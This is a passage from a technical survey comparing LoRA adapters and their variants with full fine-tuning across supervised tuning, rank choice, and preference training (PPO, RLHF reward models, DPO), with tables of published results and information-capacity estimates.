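If poor settings partly explain LoRA's low scores, they may also partly explain the improvements that researchers credit to new kinds of adapter. For example, PiSSA starts the adapter from the largest rank-one pieces of the pretrained matrix and MiLoRA from the smallest, yet both scored higher than LoRA in the papers that introduced them, on what seem to be the same tests.

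Lee and Lee traced the conflicting results for PiSSA and MiLoRA to batch size. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and each method's original experiments had used a batch size that favoured it. Plain LoRA beat both when each method was run at its own best batch size.

The learning rate can also reverse the ranking. These are some of Lee and colleagues' accuracies for Gemma-3-1B on math, with rank 128 and a batch size of 64. DoRA is a LoRA variant that trains the magnitude and direction of the weights separately.

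| Method | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Rate 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Best of 12 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.1 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| PiSSA | 13.7 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| MiLoRA | 11.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| DoRA | 9.2 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

Testing only the lowest of these learning rates would show PiSSA beating LoRA by 4.6 points. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

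PiSSA needs a lower learning rate than LoRA because its loss curves more sharply at the start of training. If the curvature is λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Above η = 2/λ, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows. Ten times the curvature therefore requires about a tenth of the learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature, and its best rate was about ten times lower. The relation is only rough for other variants. LoRA-GA, which starts from the gradient of the full matrix, had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

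Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including LoFT, which Tastan and colleagues had designed to imitate full fine-tuning. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. On Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, where they tested fewer methods, the largest gap was 1.81 points. He and colleagues found similar results for 20 variants. Together, these findings are strong evidence that most of the reported advantages come from training settings.

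Some small advantages may be real. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers searched learning rates thoroughly and still found an improvement of about 2%. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, DoRA scored up to 1.1 points higher than LoRA at rank 8. But they tested instruction following only with LoRA and DoRA on one small model, so they have little evidence about chat.

Better settings also don't remove every gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Even after learning-rate searches, O'Neill and colleagues found a small difference in loss, and Biderman and colleagues found a larger gap at low ranks in their code-instruction results.

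### Checklist for a reported gap

- Did the researchers search for the learning rate separately for each method, with about the same number of trials? The best rate should lie inside the range they tried, not at its edge. A tenfold ratio is a good place to start but does not replace a search.
- In a comparison of ranks, how did alpha change? If both alpha and the learning rate stayed fixed, a finding that rank makes no difference is weak.
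- Did the adapters cover the MLP matrices?
- How large were the batches? At 256 or more, a smaller batch might shrink the gap.
- Was the frozen model in 4-bit precision? If so, look for a 16-bit adapter trained with the same settings.
- Did each method train long enough, and did the researchers choose its checkpoint in the same way?
- How many times did they repeat each run? Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method missed about three in four real improvements and reported a false one about one time in ten.

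## What rank chat behaviour needs

Published evidence suggests that an adapter could need a rank anywhere from 1 to about 2,000, largely because researchers have measured different things. An adapter needs a very high rank to copy the weight update of full fine-tuning, but a much lower one may be enough to match its chat scores. The rank it needs to store the training conversations depends on how much text they contain.

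### Copying the weight update

Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the weight updates from full fine-tuning in their continued pretraining on Python code. At eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the tuned ones and applied a singular value decomposition to each difference. They counted how many rank-one components were needed to capture 90% of the update's squared size.

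One query matrix in a late layer of Llama-2-7B required more than 1,500 of a possible 4,096 pieces. Across the model, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank at the first checkpoint, and it grew with further training. It was higher for MLP matrices than for attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

Biderman and colleagues did not analyse instruction tuning, but they suggest that its updates may have a lower rank. Dennis and colleagues' customer-service models offer some evidence on this, and in them even the best possible rank-128 approximation captured only about half of the update's squared size, or less.

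An ordinary adapter's rank is too low to reproduce such an update, but the adapter may not need to. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning does not usually produce a low-rank solution, but they point out that their analysis does not rule one out. Their finding is unsurprising, since nothing in full fine-tuning favours a low rank.

They also found that the update's singular values fall off much like those of the pretrained matrix, and that adding a little random noise to a matrix gives a similar pattern. A simple example shows why noise matters here. Suppose that a 4096 by 4096 update consists of one useful piece and random noise:

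ΔW = s·uvᵀ + N

The vectors u and v have length 1, so the useful piece has size s. If the noise N has a total size of 3s, the useful piece accounts for s²/(s² + 9s²) = 10% of the squared size, and it takes about 2,000 pieces to reach 90%.

When the layer receives an input of length 1 along v, the useful piece adds a vector of length s to the output. The noise is spread over 4,096 input directions, so it adds a vector of length only about 3s/√4096 = 0.047s. A rank-1 adapter that learned s·uvᵀ would miss 90% of the update but still reproduce its effect on this input to within about 5%.

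It is unclear how much of a real update is dispensable in this way. The optimizer may cause some of the dispensable changes. Biderman and colleagues used LionW, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient, so weights that hardly affect the task can move as far as the important ones. A direct test would keep only the largest 16 or 256 pieces of the update and rerun the code test.

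Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning in this experiment, and Biderman and colleagues suggest the high rank of the full fine-tuning update as a possible reason. But the adapters also had far too few parameters to store what 20 billion tokens could contain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of limited rank from that of limited capacity.

### Matching the chat scores

Dettmers and colleagues ran the best-known rank sweep for instruction tuning. They trained adapters on Alpaca over a frozen 4-bit LLaMA 7B and plotted the results for ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64. At each rank they tried several combinations of other settings, with three random seeds for each. All the ROUGE-L scores fall between about 64 and 65, with no visible trend by rank.

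ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and a reference, then combines the fraction of each text that the series covers into a score. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches five of six words and scores 83 out of 100, while the correct answer "Canberra" scores 29. ROUGE-L could therefore easily miss a difference in quality between two ranks.

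Alpha also stayed fixed in this sweep, which may have held back the higher ranks.

Other sweeps have used different data and better measures:

| Sweep | Ranks | Training data | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, mixed chat data | 16, 64, 256 | 326,000 examples | MT-bench | All within one standard error of full fine-tuning |
| Biderman and colleagues, code | 16, 64, 256 | 110,000 examples | HumanEval | Higher ranks did better, and only 256 matched full fine-tuning |
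| Biderman and colleagues, math | 16, 64, 256 | 395,000 examples | GSM8K | Best scores of 0.580, 0.624 and 0.634, against 0.642 for full fine-tuning |
| Thinking Machines | 1 to 512 | One pass over Tulu3 | Loss | Lower ranks fell behind earlier |
| Kirkby and O'Neill | 1 to 64 | 1,000 to 30,000 clinical notes | Judge model | Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8 to 128 | 5,000 examples per task | Loss | Small gain up to rank 64, almost none beyond |
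| Dennis and colleagues | 32, 128 | 1,912 to 6,264 conversations | Judge models | Both ranks below full fine-tuning, with little or no gain from 128 |

Rank makes the clearest difference on tasks with right or wrong answers and in measurements of loss. MT-bench, the only test of general conversation in the table, shows no effect of rank, but it is too imprecise to rule out a modest disadvantage at rank 16.

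Biderman and colleagues conclude that rank 16 is competitive in conversation and causes minimal forgetting, but does worse in specific subjects such as math. They leave the reason to future work. A chat model whose users often ask for calculations or code may therefore need a higher rank, even if it scores well on conversation at rank 16.

The researchers' recommendations differ in the same way as their data. Biderman and colleagues recommend rank 256 if memory allows, because ranks 16 to 64 tended to fall short on code. Kirkby and O'Neill, whose clinical notes follow a template, recommend rank 8 or 16 by default and 32 if the adapter shows signs of running out of capacity. They say they routinely use ranks 16 to 64 on much larger customer datasets without seeing such signs, but they can't publish those results.

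### Adapters with fewer parameters than rank 1

Rank 1 is the smallest possible LoRA adapter, and on a 4096 by 4096 matrix it has 8,192 trainable numbers. Newer designs go below this by freezing most of the adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe one of them, LoRA-XS, as

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V contain the r largest singular values of the pretrained matrix and their singular vectors, and they stay frozen. Training changes only R, which is r × r. At rank 64, R has 64² = 4,096 numbers, half as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

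VeRA freezes even more parameters. According to He and colleagues, it shares one pair of random matrices across the whole model and trains only two lists of numbers for each weight matrix, one to rescale the random directions and one to rescale the outputs. At rank 1024, a weight matrix with 4,096 outputs has 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 trained numbers.

Both adapters train fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA, yet their updates can have ranks of 64 and 1,024. The higher rank allows an update to have more independent directions, but having so few parameters limits how freely training can choose the update. If such an adapter matches full fine-tuning, this shows that a few parameters are enough, but not that a low rank is.

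Among the small adapters tested on general instruction data, DomLoRA has had some of the most striking results. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, put a single rank-64 LoRA adapter on one MLP matrix and froze the rest of the model. To choose the matrix, they estimated how large a gradient an adapter in each position would receive at the start of training:

(alpha/r)² × r × S / (3k)

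Here S is the average squared size of the full matrix's gradient on a few examples, and k is the length of the matrix's input vector. In Qwen3-8B, one of the 252 candidate matrices, in layer 6, accounted for 14.7–18.2% of the total on one instruction dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the leading matrix was in layer 1. The choice was the same for all four datasets tested.

On the Llama model, this adapter has 1.2 million parameters, less than half as many as rank 1 on every matrix. After training on 100,000 examples from Tülu 3, it averaged 61.8 on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, compared with 58.2 for rank-64 LoRA spread across the model. Zhang and colleagues also report that the adapter does better on average over a wider set of tasks that includes MT-bench.

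These results are weaker evidence about turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The Llama model was already an assistant, so it had much less to learn, and a smaller change may have scored higher partly because it damaged the model less. Both adapters also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the main comparison, which Ivison and colleagues used for full fine-tuning of a 7B model. Adapters usually need about ten times that rate, so the broad adapter would probably have done better with a higher one.

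Kirkby and O'Neill had less success with LoRA-XS. They trained on conversations generated by GPT-5, in which an agent searches insurance documents before answering a customer. Even after they searched for a good learning rate, LoRA-XS at ranks 64 and 128 had a higher loss than rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3-32B. It caught up at rank 1024, but at that rank it saved few parameters. The parameter counts they give for other ranks imply about 7.3 million per layer for rank-1024 LoRA-XS and 7.9 million for rank-64 LoRA, although they write in their article that LoRA-XS has about twice as many as LoRA.

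On Qwen3-4B, LoRA-XS at rank 256 came close to rank-16 LoRA with half as many parameters. Kirkby and O'Neill had expected a 10- to 15-fold reduction, based on the original LoRA-XS results. Those results came from GLUE and common-sense questions, so the method may work less well on longer conversations.

Kirkby and O'Neill also tried to find better directions for LoRA-XS. They ran a few steps of full fine-tuning and used the largest components of the resulting update as the frozen matrices. This worked worse than using those of the pretrained matrix. A few steps give only a noisy estimate of the final update, so the result is weak evidence about how well the directions of a finished update would work.

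Even smaller adapters do badly in supervised training. In TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues replaced R with a fixed random combination of a few trained numbers. After supervised training on grade-school math, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. The paper reports the model's untrained score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so it is hard to tell how much the smallest adapters improved the model, if at all.

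*BoostLoRA* (2026) overcomes the limits of a single tiny adapter by training several in turn, each on examples the current model gets wrong. The sum of T adapters, each of rank r, can reach rank rT. The method scored 89.1% on grade-school math, compared with 87.2% for the best single TinyLoRA adapter and 87.0% for full fine-tuning. Math problems have one right answer, so these scores don't show that such small adapters could teach a model to hold a conversation.

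### Storing the training conversations

For Guanaco 7B, the capacity estimate described earlier (2 bits per adapter parameter, 1 bit per training token) is simple to work out.

The training set had 9,209 conversations in the published version of the QLoRA paper, and Dettmers and colleagues cut each one off at 512 tokens. They trained on the users' messages as well as the replies, so every token counts:

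9,209 × 512 = 4.7 million tokens, or about 4.7 million bits

In LLaMA 7B, each attention matrix adds 8,192 adapter parameters per unit of rank, and each MLP matrix adds 15,104. There are four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in each of 32 layers:

32 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) = 2.5 million parameters

A rank-1 adapter can therefore store about 5 million bits, just enough for the whole dataset. The rank-64 adapter that Dettmers and colleagues used can store about 320 million bits, 68 times the dataset's estimated content at 1 bit per token. The messages may carry more than 1 bit per token because volunteers wrote them in 35 languages, but even at 3 bits per token, a rank of 3 would be enough.

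The same rank also gives an adapter more capacity in a larger model. LLaMA 65B has about 12.5 million adapter parameters per unit of rank, five times as many as the 7B version. Guanaco 65B was trained on the same conversations at the same rank, so its adapter had even more unused capacity.

This may also explain why rank made no difference in the Alpaca sweep. The settings Dettmers and colleagues list for Alpaca cut answers off at 128 tokens, so the 52,000 answers had at most 6.6 million tokens. A rank-8 adapter could store 40 million bits. If the sweep used the same limit, its lowest rank, 8, had six times the capacity needed at one bit per token, and only rank 1 would have been too small.

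Current datasets can be far larger. A million conversations with 500 response tokens each contain 500 million bits, at one bit per token. Each unit of rank on Llama-3.1-8B stores about 5.5 million bits, so an adapter would need a rank of about 91. Thinking Machines Lab's more cautious rule of one parameter per response token gives a rank of about 183. A dataset of 100,000 long worked solutions with 10,000 tokens each is larger still, at a billion tokens.

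The estimate can be checked against experiments that tried several ranks:

| Data and model | Tokens | Estimated rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, Qwen3-4B | 6–30 million | 2–8 | Rank 4 fell behind, rank 8 kept up |
| Code instructions, Llama-2-7B | 73 million | 15 | Ranks 16 and 64 fell short, rank 256 matched |
| Math instructions, Llama-2-7B | 103 million | 21 | Rank 16 fell short, rank 64 came close |
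| Tülu-v2-mix, Llama-2-7B | Up to 358 million | Up to 72 | Rank 16 matched on MT-bench |

The estimate for clinical notes is a range because Kirkby and O'Neill give two figures for the length of a note. The token counts for the other three datasets include prompts, so the true values should be lower.

The estimate was far too low for code, perhaps because small adapters learn too slowly to use their capacity in a normal training run. It was probably too high for Tülu-v2-mix, at least for the abilities MT-bench measures, because a model doesn't need to memorize the arbitrary wording of its training conversations. Dettmers and colleagues' results suggest the same. Tripling the number of tokens by using 150,000 examples instead of 50,000 raised average MMLU accuracy only from 39.3% to 40.0%.

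Kirkby and O'Neill argue that counting tokens is misleading because some tokens carry little information. A clinical note follows a template, and the visit transcript largely determines its content, so each token may carry much less than 1 bit. They expect that some repetitive business tasks need only rank 4 to 8 even with hundreds of thousands of examples, while varied mathematical proofs might need rank 64 or more with far fewer. These estimates come from their experience, and they have not yet tested them rigorously.

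They also ask whether users' messages should count towards the information an adapter must store when the model trains only on the replies. In their example, 10 million reply tokens and 40 million user tokens might contain anywhere from 10 to 50 million bits. The lower figure seems to be the right upper bound, because the model receives the user's message as input and the adapter has to store only what the message leaves uncertain about the reply.

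The estimate also treats all parameters as equal. An attention-only adapter does worse than an MLP adapter of the same size, and DomLoRA did well with one adapter in a carefully chosen place. An adapter may therefore have enough total capacity but too low a rank in the matrices that matter most for a particular skill. A developer can check for this by training at the estimated rank and at four times that rank, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and comparing the models' answers as well as their loss.

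## Whether preference tuning needs more than an adapter

Based on the capacity estimate, small adapters should suit preference tuning even better than supervised tuning, because a judgment between two responses contains far less information than the responses do. Reinforcement learning experiments mostly support this. There is less evidence about DPO, and the argument is also weaker for it, because DPO trains directly on the text of responses that another model may have written.

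### How the judgments enter training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which outputs a score for a response. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the usual loss is

−log σ(score(x, y₁) − score(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

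A common algorithm for training the chat model on these scores is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. Developers usually also subtract a KL penalty, so that the model maximizes

score − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the response, π₀ is that probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the model less likely to drift towards poor text that happens to get high scores.

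DPO replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) (*Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, 2025), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. Substituting this reward into the loss above gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on stored pairs. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO therefore needs no new answers during training, unlike PPO.

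### PPO with a rank-8 adapter

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) was an early test of adapters at this stage. Sun and colleagues ran PPO on LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices, which reduced the hardware from eight GPUs to two. They compared the result with a fully tuned PPO model from AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for such experiments. Their starting model and reward model also came from AlpacaFarm, so they used the adapter only for the final PPO stage.

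Judge models compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A separate test, FActScore, measured the share of factual claims that were correct in biographies of 183 people:

| Model | Win rate, % | Correct claims, % | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 37.0 | 39.7 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7 | 34.5 | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5 | 39.4 | 171 |
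| LoRA, no KL penalty | 48.2 | 38.4 | 218 |

The adapter's lead of 0.8 points is too small to mean much, because with 805 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. But both methods gained about ten points over the starting model, which is good evidence that a small adapter can achieve most of the improvement from PPO.

The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the LoRA runs took 100 steps while the AlpacaFarm model had trained for the equivalent of 40. More training would not necessarily have helped the AlpacaFarm model, since its developers had found that it did best in a range that included 40 and had chosen their checkpoint by win rate. The result also depended on alpha, which Sun and colleagues set to 64. Lowering it to 1 removed about six points, more than half of the improvement from PPO.

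Sun and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, and the win rate did not fall. They suggest that the adapter itself acts as regularization, because most of the model's weights stay frozen. That might be true, but they lacked the resources to train a fully fine-tuned model without the penalty, and its win rate might not have fallen either.

Their measurements also show that the adapter alone did not keep the model's outputs close to the original. At step 180, the KL divergence, which measures how far the token probabilities had moved, was about six times as large without the penalty as with the standard penalty. Win rates generally rose at first and then fell as the divergence grew. Stopping at about 100 steps probably helped limit the divergence, which is usually the purpose of the penalty.

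The factuality result favours LoRA more clearly than the win rate does. Longer biographies offer more chances for error, but length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the LoRA model without the penalty wrote almost as much as the fully tuned one and was nearly four points more accurate. But the comparison includes only one fully tuned PPO model, so the difference could come from that particular run.

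### Reward models and policies at Google

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in both parts of RLHF, training the reward model and training the policy (the model that writes the responses). Policies for the same task learned from the same reward model, so differences in the reward did not affect the comparison. All the adapters were on attention matrices.

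Reward models trained with adapters did well even at very low ranks. For PaLM 2 S, the largest text model tuned, the fully fine-tuned reward model picked the more harmless response in 76.6% of pairs, and those with adapters of rank 1 to 16 did so in 75.0–79.1%. On helpfulness, the fully fine-tuned model scored 83.2% and those with adapters scored 80.9–82.2%.

The policies varied more. A larger PaLM 2 model judged their responses:

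| PaLM 2 S policy | Harmless, % | Helpfulness wins, % | Reddit summary wins, % | Correct phone actions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 77.7 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 |

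According to the paper's main text, policies improve as the rank rises, but according to the caption of its results table, they don't vary significantly. The scores suggest that the effect of rank depends on the task. Rank made no difference to harmlessness, where every model scored near the maximum and a model could score well by refusing to help. On the task of choosing the next step in operating an Android phone, a rank-1 adapter learned nothing measurable, and a rank-16 adapter did better than full fine-tuning.

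Sidahmed and colleagues compare full fine-tuning with the best of the four adapter ranks on each task, which gives the adapters a small advantage. Even so, the best adapter scored 1.7 points below full fine-tuning on helpfulness, the task closest to ordinary chat.

The gap was much larger with the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS. On Reddit summaries, its win rate was 48.4% with full fine-tuning and 31.7% with a rank-16 adapter, although the paper describes adapters as falling only marginally short at this size. The learning rate may explain the gap. Sidahmed and colleagues tuned the reward models' learning rate separately for each method, and the best rate on harmlessness was 20 times higher for LoRA. For the policies that wrote Reddit summaries, they list a single rate, 10⁻⁵, without distinguishing between the methods.

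The savings were also smaller for policies than for reward models. LoRA reduced peak memory by 26–57% in reward-model training but by only 20–26% when policies were trained with reinforcement learning, which requires keeping several models in memory and takes time to generate responses.

### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines offers an explanation for why low ranks do so well in reinforcement learning. In a policy-gradient method, which includes PPO, the model writes a response and receives a reward at the end. Leaving out some refinements, the update for one response is

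(advantage) × (gradient of the response's log probability)

The model samples the response itself, so the text contains no new information about what earns a reward. That information comes only from the advantage, a single number equal to the reward minus what the model usually gets. If the reward only records whether the response is right or wrong, each response (an episode) supplies at most one bit, regardless of its length.

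A pass/fail reward often supplies less than one bit of information per attempt. If the model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, each attempt supplies 0.47 bits on average. If it never solves the problem, its attempts supply no information and it learns nothing from them.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

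A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so it had ample capacity for the information learned in training. By the same reasoning, Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result of a much larger run, DeepSeek's training of its reasoning model R1-Zero. That run used 5.3 million episodes, which provided at most 5.3 million bits of information.

The experiments matched the prediction. On both MATH and GSM8K, adapters on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs, even at rank 1. The researchers chose a Llama model because pretraining data had already improved the Qwen models' mathematics, which made it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added.

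A larger test used Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a harder collection of problems. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning produced almost identical improvement. The results were similar on AIME, a competition whose problems were not in the training data. Models trained with either method also learned to write longer solutions, checking their work and going back to correct it.

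Two smaller reproductions found similar results. In Hugging Face's guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' experiments, a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3-3B followed the full fine-tuning reward curve for 500 steps. mlsquare found that adapters could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning when there was little data.

All of these rewards came from checking whether an answer was correct, not from people's preferences. A mathematics score is weak evidence of whether a chatbot is tactful, clear or pleasant to use.

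The information argument also applies to RLHF, although each response can supply more than one bit because a reward model gives a graded score. Sun and colleagues' experiment used 100 steps of 256 responses each, or 25,600 responses in total. Even at 16 bits per score, that is only about 410,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on LLaMA 7B's attention matrices has about a million parameters, which can store about 2 million bits at the usual 2 bits per parameter.

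But enough capacity does not guarantee good results. A rank-1 adapter made no progress on Sidahmed and colleagues' phone task, although it probably had enough capacity to hold the information in the rewards.

*SRPO* (2026) found a small gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in a different kind of training, in which a model reflects on its attempts at a task and then learns from the results. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, and LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of that score, a gap of about 1.6 points. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is about half a problem.

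### The two versions of Zephyr

Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B in 2023, offers a useful comparison for DPO. Its developers had not tried LoRA, but wrote in the *Zephyr* paper that they expected similar results with it. They later released two versions of the recipe in *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, one using full fine-tuning for both the supervised stage and DPO, and the other using QLoRA for both. The supervised stage trains on conversations, and DPO then makes one pass over pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, with preference labels from GPT-4.

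Hugging Face reports results for *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* and *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* on pairs held out from training. Results are also available for another upload of *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* and two reruns of full fine-tuning, one *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* run and one by Borise, a Hugging Face user. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher DPO reward, and margin is the average difference between the two responses' rewards.

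| Run | Loss | Accuracy, % | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, original | 0.547 | 74.2 | 0.66 |
| QLoRA, second upload | 0.533 | 76.6 | 0.82 |
| Full, original (84% of the way through) | 0.505 | 75.4 | 1.02 |
| Full, first rerun | 0.503 | 76.2 | 0.94 |
| Full, Borise's rerun | 0.500 | 78.5 | 1.00 |

Full fine-tuning has the lower loss in every run. A model that cannot tell the responses apart has a loss of 0.693, so the QLoRA runs achieved roughly 77% and 84% of full fine-tuning's improvement over that baseline. The accuracies overlap, however, and much of the gap in loss may come from QLoRA's smaller margins. The QLoRA models favoured the preferred responses less strongly, even when they ranked the pairs correctly.

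It is hard to say how much of this is due to the adapter. QLoRA's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used in the first full rerun, which is about the right ratio. But the original full run's batches were about twice as large as the original QLoRA run's, and the two versions started DPO from different supervised models. QLoRA also kept its frozen weights in 4-bit precision.

More importantly, these figures measure how well the models rank other models' responses, while users care about what a model writes, so a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean a better chatbot. Zephyr overfitted after one pass of DPO, reaching perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but this did not harm its MT-bench results. A fair test would give both versions the same chat evaluation.

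### Whether DPO also learns one bit at a time

A preference label records which of two responses is better, so it holds at most one bit. If DPO could learn only that label from each pair, the roughly 61,000 pairs in the Zephyr recipe would supply at most about 61,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter would have far more capacity than necessary.

But the texts enter the gradient as well. With m as the margin for a pair, each DPO step moves the weights in the direction

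β σ(−m) × (gradient of log π(y₁|x) − gradient of log π(y₂|x))

The preference label determines which response's gradient is added and which is subtracted. Each gradient depends on every token in its response. Whether those tokens give the model new information depends on who wrote them.

Suppose a user asks when an office closes. The preferred response gives 18:42 and the rejected one gives 17:15. The label is one bit, but the gradient makes the specific time 18:42 more probable. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so if the model initially gave every minute equal probability, the pair could teach it up to log₂ 1,440 = 10.5 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to generate 18:42 itself, and each wrong guess would rule out only one time.

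The one-bit limit therefore carries over to DPO if the model being trained wrote both responses, since it could have produced that text without the raters. A fixed collection of responses from other models is not subject to the limit, because it can contain facts and phrasing that are unfamiliar to the model. Thinking Machines makes no claim about DPO and warns that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

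The Zephyr results allow a rough upper bound for such a collection. Before DPO, the QLoRA version gave the preferred held-out responses an average log probability of −250 nats and the rejected ones −252. Encoding both responses therefore takes 502 nats, or about 724 bits. If the training pairs are similar, the total is

61,000 × (724 + 1) = 44 million bits

Each unit of adapter rank on Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly the same size as Mistral 7B, holds about 5.5 million bits. By this count, DPO on the Zephyr data would need an adapter of rank 8 at most, instead of rank 1.

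The true requirement is probably well below this bound, because DPO does not train the model to memorize the responses. It updates the model using the difference between two gradients, so much of what the responses have in common cancels out. Memorizing the preferred responses would have made them more probable, but in the original QLoRA run their log probability fell by an average of 86 nats. The log probability of the rejected responses fell by 153 nats, and this larger fall produced the margin.

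So the right limit for a fixed dataset lies between one bit per pair and the full text. The most direct way to narrow the range would be to run DPO at ranks 1, 8 and 64, once on pairs written by the model itself and once on pairs from other models. If the texts matter, rank 1 should fall behind only on the second set.

Recent projects have used adapters with ranks from 8 to 64 for DPO. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used rank 8, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used rank 16 on 4-bit models with 14 billion weights, and *OI-Bench* (2026) used rank 64. These choices show what researchers consider practical, but we can only tell whether an adapter did worse than full fine-tuning by comparing it with a fully tuned model trained on the same preference pairs.

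### Which stages used an adapter

An adapter has an easier job if it only has to refine a model that full fine-tuning has already turned into an assistant. The main comparisons differ in this respect:

| Comparison | Starting model | Stages trained with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Fully tuned on instructions | PPO only |
| Sidahmed and colleagues | Already tuned on examples of the task | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
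| Zephyr with QLoRA | Pretrained Mistral 7B | Supervised tuning and DPO |
| Thinking Machines | Pretrained Llama or Qwen | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no supervised stage |

Sun and colleagues' result supports using an adapter for PPO, but not for the whole pipeline. Their final model differs from pretrained LLaMA by a full-rank update plus a rank-8 one. A developer who copies this approach saves less storage, because the adapter works only with the fully tuned weights.

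*Zephyr* reports that its models could not learn from the preference data at all when the supervised stage was skipped. Thinking Machines succeeded without a supervised stage, probably because a pretrained model already solves some mathematics problems and so earns some reward from the start.

Only the comparison with the QLoRA version of Zephyr covers both stages of building a chatbot from a pretrained model, and it has no chat scores. A better experiment would train four models on the same conversations and preference pairs, one for each combination of adapter and full fine-tuning across the two stages. It would show whether a small drop in performance from using an adapter in the supervised stage persists, grows, or disappears after DPO.
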